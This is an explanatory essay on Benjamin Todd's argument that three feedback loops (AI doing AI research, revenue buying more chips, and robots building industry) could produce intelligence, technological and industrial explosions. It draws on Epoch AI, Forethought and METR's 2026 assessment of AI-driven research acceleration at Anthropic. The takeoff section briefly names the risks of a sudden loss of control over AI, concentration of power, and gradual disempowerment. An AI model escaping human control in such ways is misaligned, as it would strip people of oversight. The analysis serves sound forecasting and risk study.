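# Benjamin Todd's three AI feedback loops: algorithms, chips and the economy

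## What Todd argues, and when a feedback loop speeds up

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI improving the inputs to its own development. The idea is about as old as the field. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine might help write its own programs. In the mid-1960s I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design its own successor. Both men had one feedback loop in mind, in which AI does research that makes AI better. Benjamin Todd, a British writer on AI and careers, adds two more loops and argues that they would speed up economic and social change enormously even if the first one fails.

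Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that tackle pressing global problems, ran it for ten years and is now its president. He studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, and he consults for an AI-focused hedge fund and for Epoch AI, a research group whose economic models he relies on. He published his main text on the subject, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, on 4 February 2026. It also appears in his Substack newsletter, and its notes cite data from December 2025. It is a primer, and most of its numbers come from other people's research, mainly that of Epoch AI and Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of advanced AI.

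Todd's argument starts from the "digital worker", his term for an AI that can carry out open-ended tasks as an employee would, rather than answer single questions. His examples are building a company, overseeing scientific experiments and controlling military hardware. Even a clever chatbot needs a person to decide what to ask next and act on the answer, so human time limits what it can contribute. A digital worker would need far less of that time, and anyone with enough chips could run more copies of it. The feedback loops arise because some of the jobs it could do involve producing more and better digital workers.

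### Three loops and three explosions

In the algorithm loop, digital workers do AI research. Better algorithms make AI more capable or reduce the computing power it needs, so the same chips can support a larger or more able research staff. In the chip loop, digital workers earn revenue that pays for more and better chips, which run more digital workers. In the economy loop, which Todd calls the robotic worker feedback loop, robots and AI produce physical goods, including more robots, factories and power plants.

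Todd also describes three "explosions", which do not correspond one-to-one with the loops. The first two loops could drive the intelligence explosion, either separately or together. It might produce superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at practically every cognitive task, or just a vast number of human-level digital workers that coordinate better than people do. Todd thinks "capabilities explosion" might be a more accurate name, since creativity, charisma and common sense would improve along with bookish intelligence.

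The technological explosion follows when those digital workers turn to science. The world has about 10 million scientists. If hundreds of millions of AIs became as productive as they are, Todd says, the effective number of researchers would rise 100-fold. That is a little high by his own figures. His worked example reaches about 540 million AIs in its second year, which makes the rise about 55-fold, and 100-fold would take roughly another year at the rate he assumes. He grants that science has many bottlenecks besides the number of scientists but, following MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), thinks a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. That would be like quantum physics, penicillin, jet aircraft and the internet all arriving between 1900 and 1910.

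The early signs he points to are AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and a study by Dragan Filimonovic, Christian Rutzer and Conny Wunsch. They found that researchers who used generative AI published about 30% more papers in 2024 than similar researchers who did not, with no loss of quality. The study covers the social and behavioural sciences and counts papers, so it is weak evidence about the pace of discovery in fields such as medicine or materials.

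Mathematics and philosophy could advance quickly inside data centres, but most other fields need laboratories, and digital workers can't do physical work without robots. Todd expects robotics to become the most profitable activity in the world at that point, which would start the economy loop and with it the industrial explosion, a rapid expansion of physical production. Inventions from the technological explosion would also make every worker, human or AI, more productive. The extra output would support more AI researchers, who would invent more. Todd calls this productivity loop "arguably" a fourth.

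Todd says outright that he does not try to assess whether or when digital workers will arrive. He assumes that AI capabilities keep advancing and asks what happens next. He also describes how this assumption could fail. Adding computing power might stop improving capabilities, or revenue might not cover the next round of investment, and AI would then level off. Restarting progress could take decades of cheaper chips and ordinary economic growth. Or AI might become superb at a few things, such as mathematics and coding, but remain unable to do so much else that the economy carries on as before. Most technologies go this way. Electric light changed a great deal, but a household with enough lamps does not keep buying more, and lamps cannot be used to make more lamps.

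### The condition that the loops share

A feedback loop can exist without speeding up. Todd says that whether the algorithm loop speeds up depends largely on whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. The same test applies to the other loops with different inputs, such as money spent on chips, or robots and factories.

The returns to a loop, written r, are the number of times output doubles when input doubles once. If r is 1, doubling the input doubles the output. If r is 1.2, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, and if r is 0.7, by about 1.6.

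A simple model shows why doublings speed up only when r is above 1. In it, the input is all the AI research done so far, and digital workers do all the new research. To double the total, they must do as much research as everyone has done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. But each doubling also improves the workers, who then do 2^r times as much research per month. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 4 months in every case.

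| Returns (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 months | 4.9 | 6.1 | 7.5 | about 121 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 | about 23 months |

When r is 1, growth is steadily exponential. Above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the intervals shrink so regularly that in the model infinitely many doublings fit into about 31 months, which is a "singularity" in the mathematical sense. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress never stops and can at first be fast by today's standards. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for this case, in which AI progress jumps when AI first takes over the research, then slows because the loop is too weak to sustain that speed.

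Todd's phrase "at least double" therefore covers two outcomes. When he explains what a "yes" would mean, he describes a population of digital researchers that doubles, finds advances that make AI twice as effective, and so can double again. Taken literally, that means r equals 1, and the loop sustains itself at a constant rate. The loop speeds up only if r is above 1, which requires each doubling of researchers to make AI more than twice as effective. The difference matters because published estimates of r for AI research fall on both sides of 1.

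Real loops also face delays that the model leaves out. Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI system takes about three months. Getting new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. In the r = 1.2 row of the table, a three-month training run starts to limit the pace by the fourth doubling, unless researchers shorten training or find improvements that don't need full retraining (fine-tuning an existing model, for instance, is much quicker). Physical limits also mean that r must eventually fall, even if it starts well above 1, because no algorithm can improve forever and no chip can use energy with perfect efficiency. The further away these limits are, the longer a loop can accelerate and the faster it can get.

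### Faster and slower takeoffs

People who accept that digital workers are coming still disagree about which loop will matter most. In a table published by 80,000 Hours, Todd sorts them into two camps, which differ over "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

The camp that expects faster change emphasises algorithms. It argues that AI may remain a long way from doing most jobs but is unusually well suited to coding and AI research, because they are purely virtual and their results are fairly easy to measure. In this scenario, 10 million digital researchers would grow to 300 million in less than a year, each smarter than a person, while daily life outside the data centre stayed much the same. Todd estimates that this intelligence explosion would take 3 to 12 months, with an accelerating industrial explosion after it. He warns of a sudden loss of control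 over AI and a sudden concentration of power, since one company could end up with 10 or 100 times the intellectual power of today's whole scientific community. He calls this the most dramatic and dangerous scenario, and says it is extremely important to prepare for.

His example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July. At the 65% rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected progress to be somewhat slower than that, because growth in training compute and human staff should slow.

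People in the slower camp think the algorithm loop will not sustain itself. They still expect all three explosions, driven by chips, robots and the productivity loop, and building up over 5 to 20 years. Todd's example is GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. He associates this path with the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of the economy and institutions little by little, with no single moment of takeover. He also notes that the faster camp tends to come from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, and the slower one from economics.

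By late 2026 the two sides were closer than such a table suggests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-author of several of the Epoch AI papers that Todd cites for the chip and economy loops. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that he had expected a debate but the two agreed on a good deal. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, yielding AI more competent than any human expert, at over 50%. Erdil put it at around 20%, so he too took the algorithm loop seriously, though his median date for full automation was 2040.

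### Todd's own expectations and their record

Todd's view falls between the camps. In February 2026 he did not expect an automated coder in 2027, but thought one very possible within ten years. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a company developing advanced AI as having an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median forecast in that update was mid-2028, moved up from late 2029, so he too thought it more likely than not that none would arrive in 2027.

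Todd thinks the algorithm loop is "more likely than not", but is unsure how far it would go. In a scenario he finds quite likely, AI keeps improving, perhaps more slowly after 2028 as computing power becomes harder to scale up. Its abilities remain uneven. It cannot plan over long periods or keep learning on the job well enough to work autonomously, but it produces enough revenue and discoveries to sustain investment. In the 2030s researchers overcome the last obstacles, the algorithm loop starts, and a fast takeoff follows later that decade. Society would have longer to prepare than in *AI 2027*, but the takeoff might happen in a world with more conflict and many more robots already in place.

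How much trust these expectations deserve depends partly on Todd's record, which he scored on 24 October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: initial training on large bodies of data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and the software that turns models into agents. So far they have. This is the nearest thing to a test of the assumption behind his feedback-loop argument, and the assumption has held for 18 months. It doesn't test the loops themselves, because capabilities can also rise when companies spend more.

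The figures that he attached to that 2025 article did less well. He counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and made formal predictions, with these results:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
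| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025, possibly on track |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | perhaps too high, but within his range |

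His two clear misses were forecasts that proved much too slow, though both were still more bullish than most of the panel's. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it as closer to going from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, before he published the feedback-loop article, so they don't make a simple case for moving that article's dates earlier.

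Progress in mathematics also surprised Todd. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, by December 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which the typical AI researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected in about 2054. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had thought that having a new insight might be much harder for AI than answering hard questions whose answers someone already knows. The difference turned out to be small, at least in mathematics, and the algorithm loop depends on AI being able to have new insights in AI research too.

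## The algorithm loop: AI doing AI research

As AI takes over research tasks, starting with writing the code for training runs, tests and experiments, its discoveries let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. The algorithm loop could be faster than the other two because a research insight can raise the output of chips already in data centres.

In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd expects AI to progress from junior engineer to mid-level engineer and then to top researcher with little human direction. There could be many AI workers well before that last stage. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had enough computing power to run about 7 million AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5, its leading model at the time. Todd thinks probably fewer than 10,000 people research the most advanced AI. That would mean at least 700 AI workers per human researcher, though Todd uses a more cautious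 figure of 100.

### From 10 million digital workers to 270 million

To show what the loop could do, Todd starts with 10 million digital workers and supposes that three years of progress happen in one. He assumes that each year of progress lets the same chips run three times as many models, so the workforce grows by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), to 270 million.

The multiplication is correct, but the threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's survey of training efficiency, which measures how fast the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling. The size of the workforce depends on the computing power needed to run a trained model. Todd acknowledges the difference in a note and says that many experts expect the two to change at similar rates. In another note he says that the number of models that can run at a fixed level of ability often rises more than tenfold a year.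 At tenfold a year, 10 million workers would become 10 billion in three years. He adds that the number could also fall if future models are larger or have to handle images and sound as well as text.

Todd also says that the 270 million would be smarter than the original 10 million. But a gain in efficiency can be used to run more copies of the same model or to run a better model, not both in full, so the figure makes most sense as a count of workers at the original level of ability. To illustrate how much ability three years could add instead, Todd points to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which he considers smaller than three years of progress. On a set of PhD-level science questions where guessing scores 25%, GPT-4 scored 31–36% and GPT-5 scored 85–86%.

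### How far the loop might run

The estimate of three years of progress in one comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Todd dates it to March 2025, but his note cites this paper, which Forethought published on 4 August. He may have been thinking of a March paper, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which argued that the loop could overcome diminishing returns but did not forecast how far it would go.

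Davidson and Houlden's model begins when AI can do all the research at an AI company, and it holds the number of chips constant. Better software means more AI labour, and that labour, together with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, produces still better software. Three inputs drive the results:

| Input | Range used |
|---|---|
| How much faster software improves once AI does all the research | 2 to 32 times |
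| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2 |
| How far software can improve before it reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) |

They ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges, treating equal ratios as equally likely. On that assumption, there is only about a 58% chance that r starts above 1, which would make the loop accelerate. Their main forecast gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress will happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will.

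Much of this comes from the initial jump in speed. At the middle of the range, software improves eight times as fast as before. If software supplied half of all recent AI progress, as they assume, AI would immediately advance at four times its recent pace. Three years of progress could then happen in one, even if r were somewhat below 1 and the pace were already falling.

The forecast Todd cites also uses a bigger "year of progress" than he does. It counts recent gains from both software and additional chips, which together raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) about tenfold a year. Three such years make a factor of 1,000. Todd took the number of years from this forecast but applied a slower yearly rate, so his figure of 270 million is lower than the forecast implies.

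All three inputs rest partly on guesswork. The estimates of r come from periods when people did the research, and may not apply to a very different workforce. The estimates of the limits are weaker still. Replying to a reader of Davidson and Houlden, one of the authors called them "especially speculative". He had asked various people how far efficiency might improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the results. He accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulations allowed for, which would put more weight on very dramatic explosions. The model could also overstate the explosion, because it assumes that full automation arrives all at once. If it arrives gradually, researchers will have used up many of the easier improvements before automation is complete.

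Todd expects the algorithm loop to "peter out quite quickly" as returns diminish. He says few people still think it could happen overnight.

### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer who was still making the sceptical case in September 2026, raised one objection in his 2014 piece *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. If a mind twice as intelligent is much more than twice as hard to design, a machine that improves itself will take longer over each step. This amounts to saying that r is below 1. The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the published estimates don't settle whether AI research gets harder that quickly.

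The main objection is that a shortage of computing power could limit this loop. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, and chips running AI researchers cannot run those tests at the same time. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would accumulate ideas it could not test.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research effort and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In a standard formula, research output is (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where C is computing power, L is research effort and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The equal weights are illustrative. The table shows how output changes when research effort rises and computing power stays fixed.

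| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the effort | With 100 times the effort | With unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 | no ceiling |

Extra AI researchers can make up for missing chips if the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is above 1. If it is below 1, computing power limits progress however many researchers are added.

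Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how these companies shifted their spending between researchers and chips as the relative prices changed. In their baseline version, which counts all research computing power alike, the elasticity was about 2.6. Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models of the day. Those models grew so much over the decade that even a laboratory with far more chips could run few such experiments. In this version the elasticity was close to zero.

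The two results are at opposite ends of the table, and ten years of data from four companies can't show which version is right. The answer depends on whether experiments on small models reliably predict what will work on large ones.

Davidson had replied to the general objection a few months earlier. He argued that economists' estimates of how labour and machinery combine come from ordinary firms and are a poor guide to a laboratory whose researchers suddenly become far more numerous, faster and cleverer. Such researchers could choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms would also reduce the computing power that many experiments need, so the same chips could run more of them. He concluded that computing power would probably not become a tight constraint until late in the process. Eth and Davidson had also found possible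 workarounds for experiments that need a lot of computing power and for training runs that last months.

These replies are strongest against a ceiling of five or six times the old pace, because a great deal could change before progress reached it. They are weaker if experiments must be run near full scale, because cleverer researchers would waste fewer experiments but would still need to run them.

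The writer Tom Reed raised a different doubt in May 2026, arguing that automating AI research need not yield general superintelligence. An AI can be excellent at improving algorithms, where a test score soon shows whether a change helped, but remain mediocre at work where feedback is slow or hard to interpret, such as running a company or judging a political situation. Improving an algorithm also doesn't supply the data or practical experience that other jobs may require. If this is right, the algorithm loop could run for some time without creating the digital workers that Todd's technological and industrial explosions depend on.

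### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

In February, Todd estimated the boost to AI researchers' productivity at "perhaps 3–30%", based partly on an informal poll of experts on AI risk. In one of his notes, he writes that a staff survey at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is consistent with a "330%" boost. This is almost certainly "3–30%" with the dash missing, since he writes the range correctly two paragraphs later in the same note.

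Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. In May, the evaluation group METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on one in a risk report, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR published better evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is a Berkeley non-profit that is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

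METR's measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared growth in that score since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. These are the results as given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

| Comparison | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
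|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

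METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra pace, it alone would be making progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

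The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the dispute about experiments, but readers cannot verify it themselves.

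In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A doubling of the pace of research due to AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed this threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

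The result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's unreleased models also make it much harder to argue that the trend is unchanged apart from one jump, at the model called Mythos. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at the company's public models could reach that conclusion.

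Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the laboratory credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

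Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic a few weeks later. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not claim that the loop runs on its own. Both accounts could be accurate, since AI can do much of the work on a model before it makes models improve faster. Google released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but frequent releases are a poor measure of how fast models improve.

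Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added evidence for both sides of the compute dispute on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This makes the algorithm loop more important, because it acts on the larger source of progress. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the concern that a lack of computing power for experiments could limit the loop.

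### Why faster progress does not show that r is above 1

If the acceleration at Anthropic keeps compounding, superintelligence and automated AI research could be very near. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In a November post quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. In February, he had thought a scenario in which the loop started in the 2030s was quite likely.

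But progress can speed up without any loop. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for an apparent jump at Anthropic. The company might have been catching up after lagging behind, trained an unusually large model, or taught its models general skills that carry over between tasks. He doubted at the time that the algorithm loop was responsible. METR's findings count against a larger training run as the cause, but given the lower figure across all developers, catching up might still explain the jump.

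Even a speed-up that came entirely from AI would not settle the value of r. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, estimates how much extra research effort is needed to double the pace of progress. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If computing power and labour matter equally in research, with an elasticity of 1, labour must rise by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the increase at four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find, and a faster pace uses up the easy ones sooner, so after several months the necessary boost might be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, although METR's criticisms of staff surveys also apply to that figure.

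If Kaplan is right that algorithms supply most of the progress, and their share is four-fifths, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast, which would take about five times the labour on Cotra's assumptions. In both cases, Todd's estimated 3–30% boost to labour is far too small to produce what METR measured, since even a 30% boost would speed up algorithms by only about 14%. Either researchers gained much more from AI during 2026, or his estimate was too low when he made it.

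By Cotra's reasoning, a large speed-up can also fade. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. The value of r indicates whether better algorithms supply enough extra labour to do that.

The simple model from the previous section shows how hard it is to tell early on whether the speed-up will fade or run away. Suppose algorithms used to double in efficiency every six months, then AI takes over the research and achieves the first doubling in three months. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 3.7, 4.5 and 5.6 months, and the fifth takes more than six, so the speed-up has gone. If r is 1.2, they take 2.6, 2.3 and 2.0 months, and progress runs away. Over the first twelve months, average progress is about 1.6 times the old pace in the fading case and 2.6 times in the runaway case. Both averages fall inside METR's interval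 of 1.5 to 2.8.

Todd's test also holds the number of chips constant, whereas Anthropic's supply was growing. People still directed the most important work, and progress can accelerate temporarily while AI takes over more tasks, even if r is below 1. A better test would track several improvements in a row after AI had taken over nearly all the research, and separate the gains due to algorithms from those due to chips. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress would be a start, but the company redacted them.

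## The chip loop: revenue, chip design and chip factories

The chip loop uses AI revenue to pay for more and better chips, whereas the algorithm loop is limited to the chips that AI companies already have. Todd writes in the 80,000 Hours article that the evidence for the chip loop is stronger than for the algorithm loop.

If the number of AI chips keeps doubling roughly every year, the 270 million digital workers in his example would become 540 million a year later. They would also be smarter, because the computing power for training would have doubled too. If a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could do the work of a human knowledge worker, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Chip production would then attract trillions of dollars, and AI companies would use many of their digital workers to speed it up.

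Todd's figures apply only once digital workers exist, and chips earned far less than that at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had computing power equal to about 2.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at that time at about $30 billion a year, or roughly $1.30 per chip per hour.

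### Why twice the chips could earn more than twice as much

AI companies use roughly half of their chips to run models and half to train them. When the number of chips doubles, they can run twice as many copies of a model, which might earn almost twice as much. They can also train the model with twice the computing power, so each copy does better work. Todd expects the two effects together to more than double revenue.

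He takes this argument from *Train once, deploy many*, which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published with Epoch AI in March 2025. A company pays to train a model once, however many copies it then runs. It can also use more of its chips for training and fewer for running the model, or the reverse. A model with more training can often reach the same performance with less computation per answer, and a model with less training can compensate by making many attempts and choosing the best.

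If that trade-off is steady, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computing power used to run models and T is the computing power used to train them. The exponent c measures how much less computing power a company needs to run its models if it trains them more. If c is 1, ten times the training computing power cuts the computing power needed to run the same work to a tenth. Doubling both I and T multiplies output by 2^(1+c), which is 4 if c is 1 and about 2.8 if c is 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier research suggested that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

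The trade-off usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that companies don't need to extend it further, because training and running can grow together. But they accept that the trade-off must eventually break down, since every task needs some minimum amount of computation. They expect increasing returns to last for a limited number of doublings.

Their result also concerns output, but the chip loop depends on revenue. They assume for simplicity that prices stay the same. If c is 1, doubling the number of chips quadruples output. But if the extra supply halved the price, revenue would only double, and if the price fell by three-quarters, revenue would not rise at all.

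### Has revenue outgrown computing power?

Todd points out that the computing power of the leading AI companies had been growing by a factor of 3–4 a year and their revenue by a factor of 4–5. At the middle of those ranges, revenue doubled about 1.2 times for each doubling of computing power.

That is a correlation, and better algorithms contributed to it. Algorithms and chips together were raising effective compute about tenfold a year, while revenue grew 4.5 times a year, so revenue doubled only about 0.65 times for each doubling of effective compute. This calculation is crude, partly because customers take time to adopt new models and revenue may still be catching up. Because algorithms were improving too, we can't tell from these figures what extra chips would have earned without those improvements.

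The growth in these companies' computing power also overstates how fast the world was making chips, because the companies took a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled.

### What a doubling of chip research buys

Todd also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research effort in semiconductors had risen 18-fold since 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Todd puts the growth in transistors between 1971 and 2011 at a million-fold. An 18-fold rise is about 4.2 doublings and a million-fold rise is about 20, so each doubling of research effort went with about 4.8 doublings of transistors.

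In his text, however, Todd says that doubling investment in chips has led to "a five times increase" in computing power. This comes from a different measure. Bloom and colleagues use a number called β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and 1/β gives the doublings of output per doubling of research:

| What the researchers measured | β | Doublings of output per doubling of research | Output multiplied by |
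|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 | 32 |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry (the figure Todd uses) | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Both semiconductor figures are far above 1, the level at which a loop starts to accelerate. This is compatible with the paper's argument that ideas are getting harder to find. A fixed number of researchers would make ever smaller percentage gains in chip performance. But if the number of researchers grew in step with performance, as it could if they were AIs running on the chips, the percentage gains would get larger whenever β was below 1.

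The exact values are less certain. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how they counted the industry's spending, which would put the transistor figure between about four and seven doublings. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods in this field, makes the more basic objection that the estimates are reliable only if research follows the formula Bloom and colleagues assumed, and their data don't establish that it does.

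A bigger problem is that Todd describes the 18-fold rise as growth in "investment in semiconductors", when Bloom and colleagues measured research and development spending, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. Doubling an order for existing chips buys about twice as many chips, or fewer if the order pushes up the price. Revenue brings the much higher returns only when it pays for research, and the gains in the study took four decades.

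Those decades also show that high returns to chip research are not enough to make progress accelerate. The loop already existed, since chip revenue funded more chip research. But a million-fold rise in transistors brought only an 18-fold rise in research effort, and progress stayed steadily exponential. For the loop to accelerate, revenue must keep pace with computing power much more closely than it did then. Digital workers might make that happen, because computing power would then be sold as labour.

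### Forethought's three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, divides the subject differently. It appeared in March 2025, almost a year before Todd's article, and Todd was among the people who commented on it. Its authors describe three loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the other things that make AI better without more computing power.
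- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Existing factories then turn out better chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and do everything from mining the raw materials onwards.

They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect data on their own staff's work. Chip research is more varied, needs physical experiments and depends on specialist knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. The delays also get longer from software research to chip research to chip production.

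Each loop would probably still be running when the next one started, so there are three kinds of intelligence explosion. Software alone could drive the first. The second, an "AI-technology" explosion, would add better chips, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, would add more factories.

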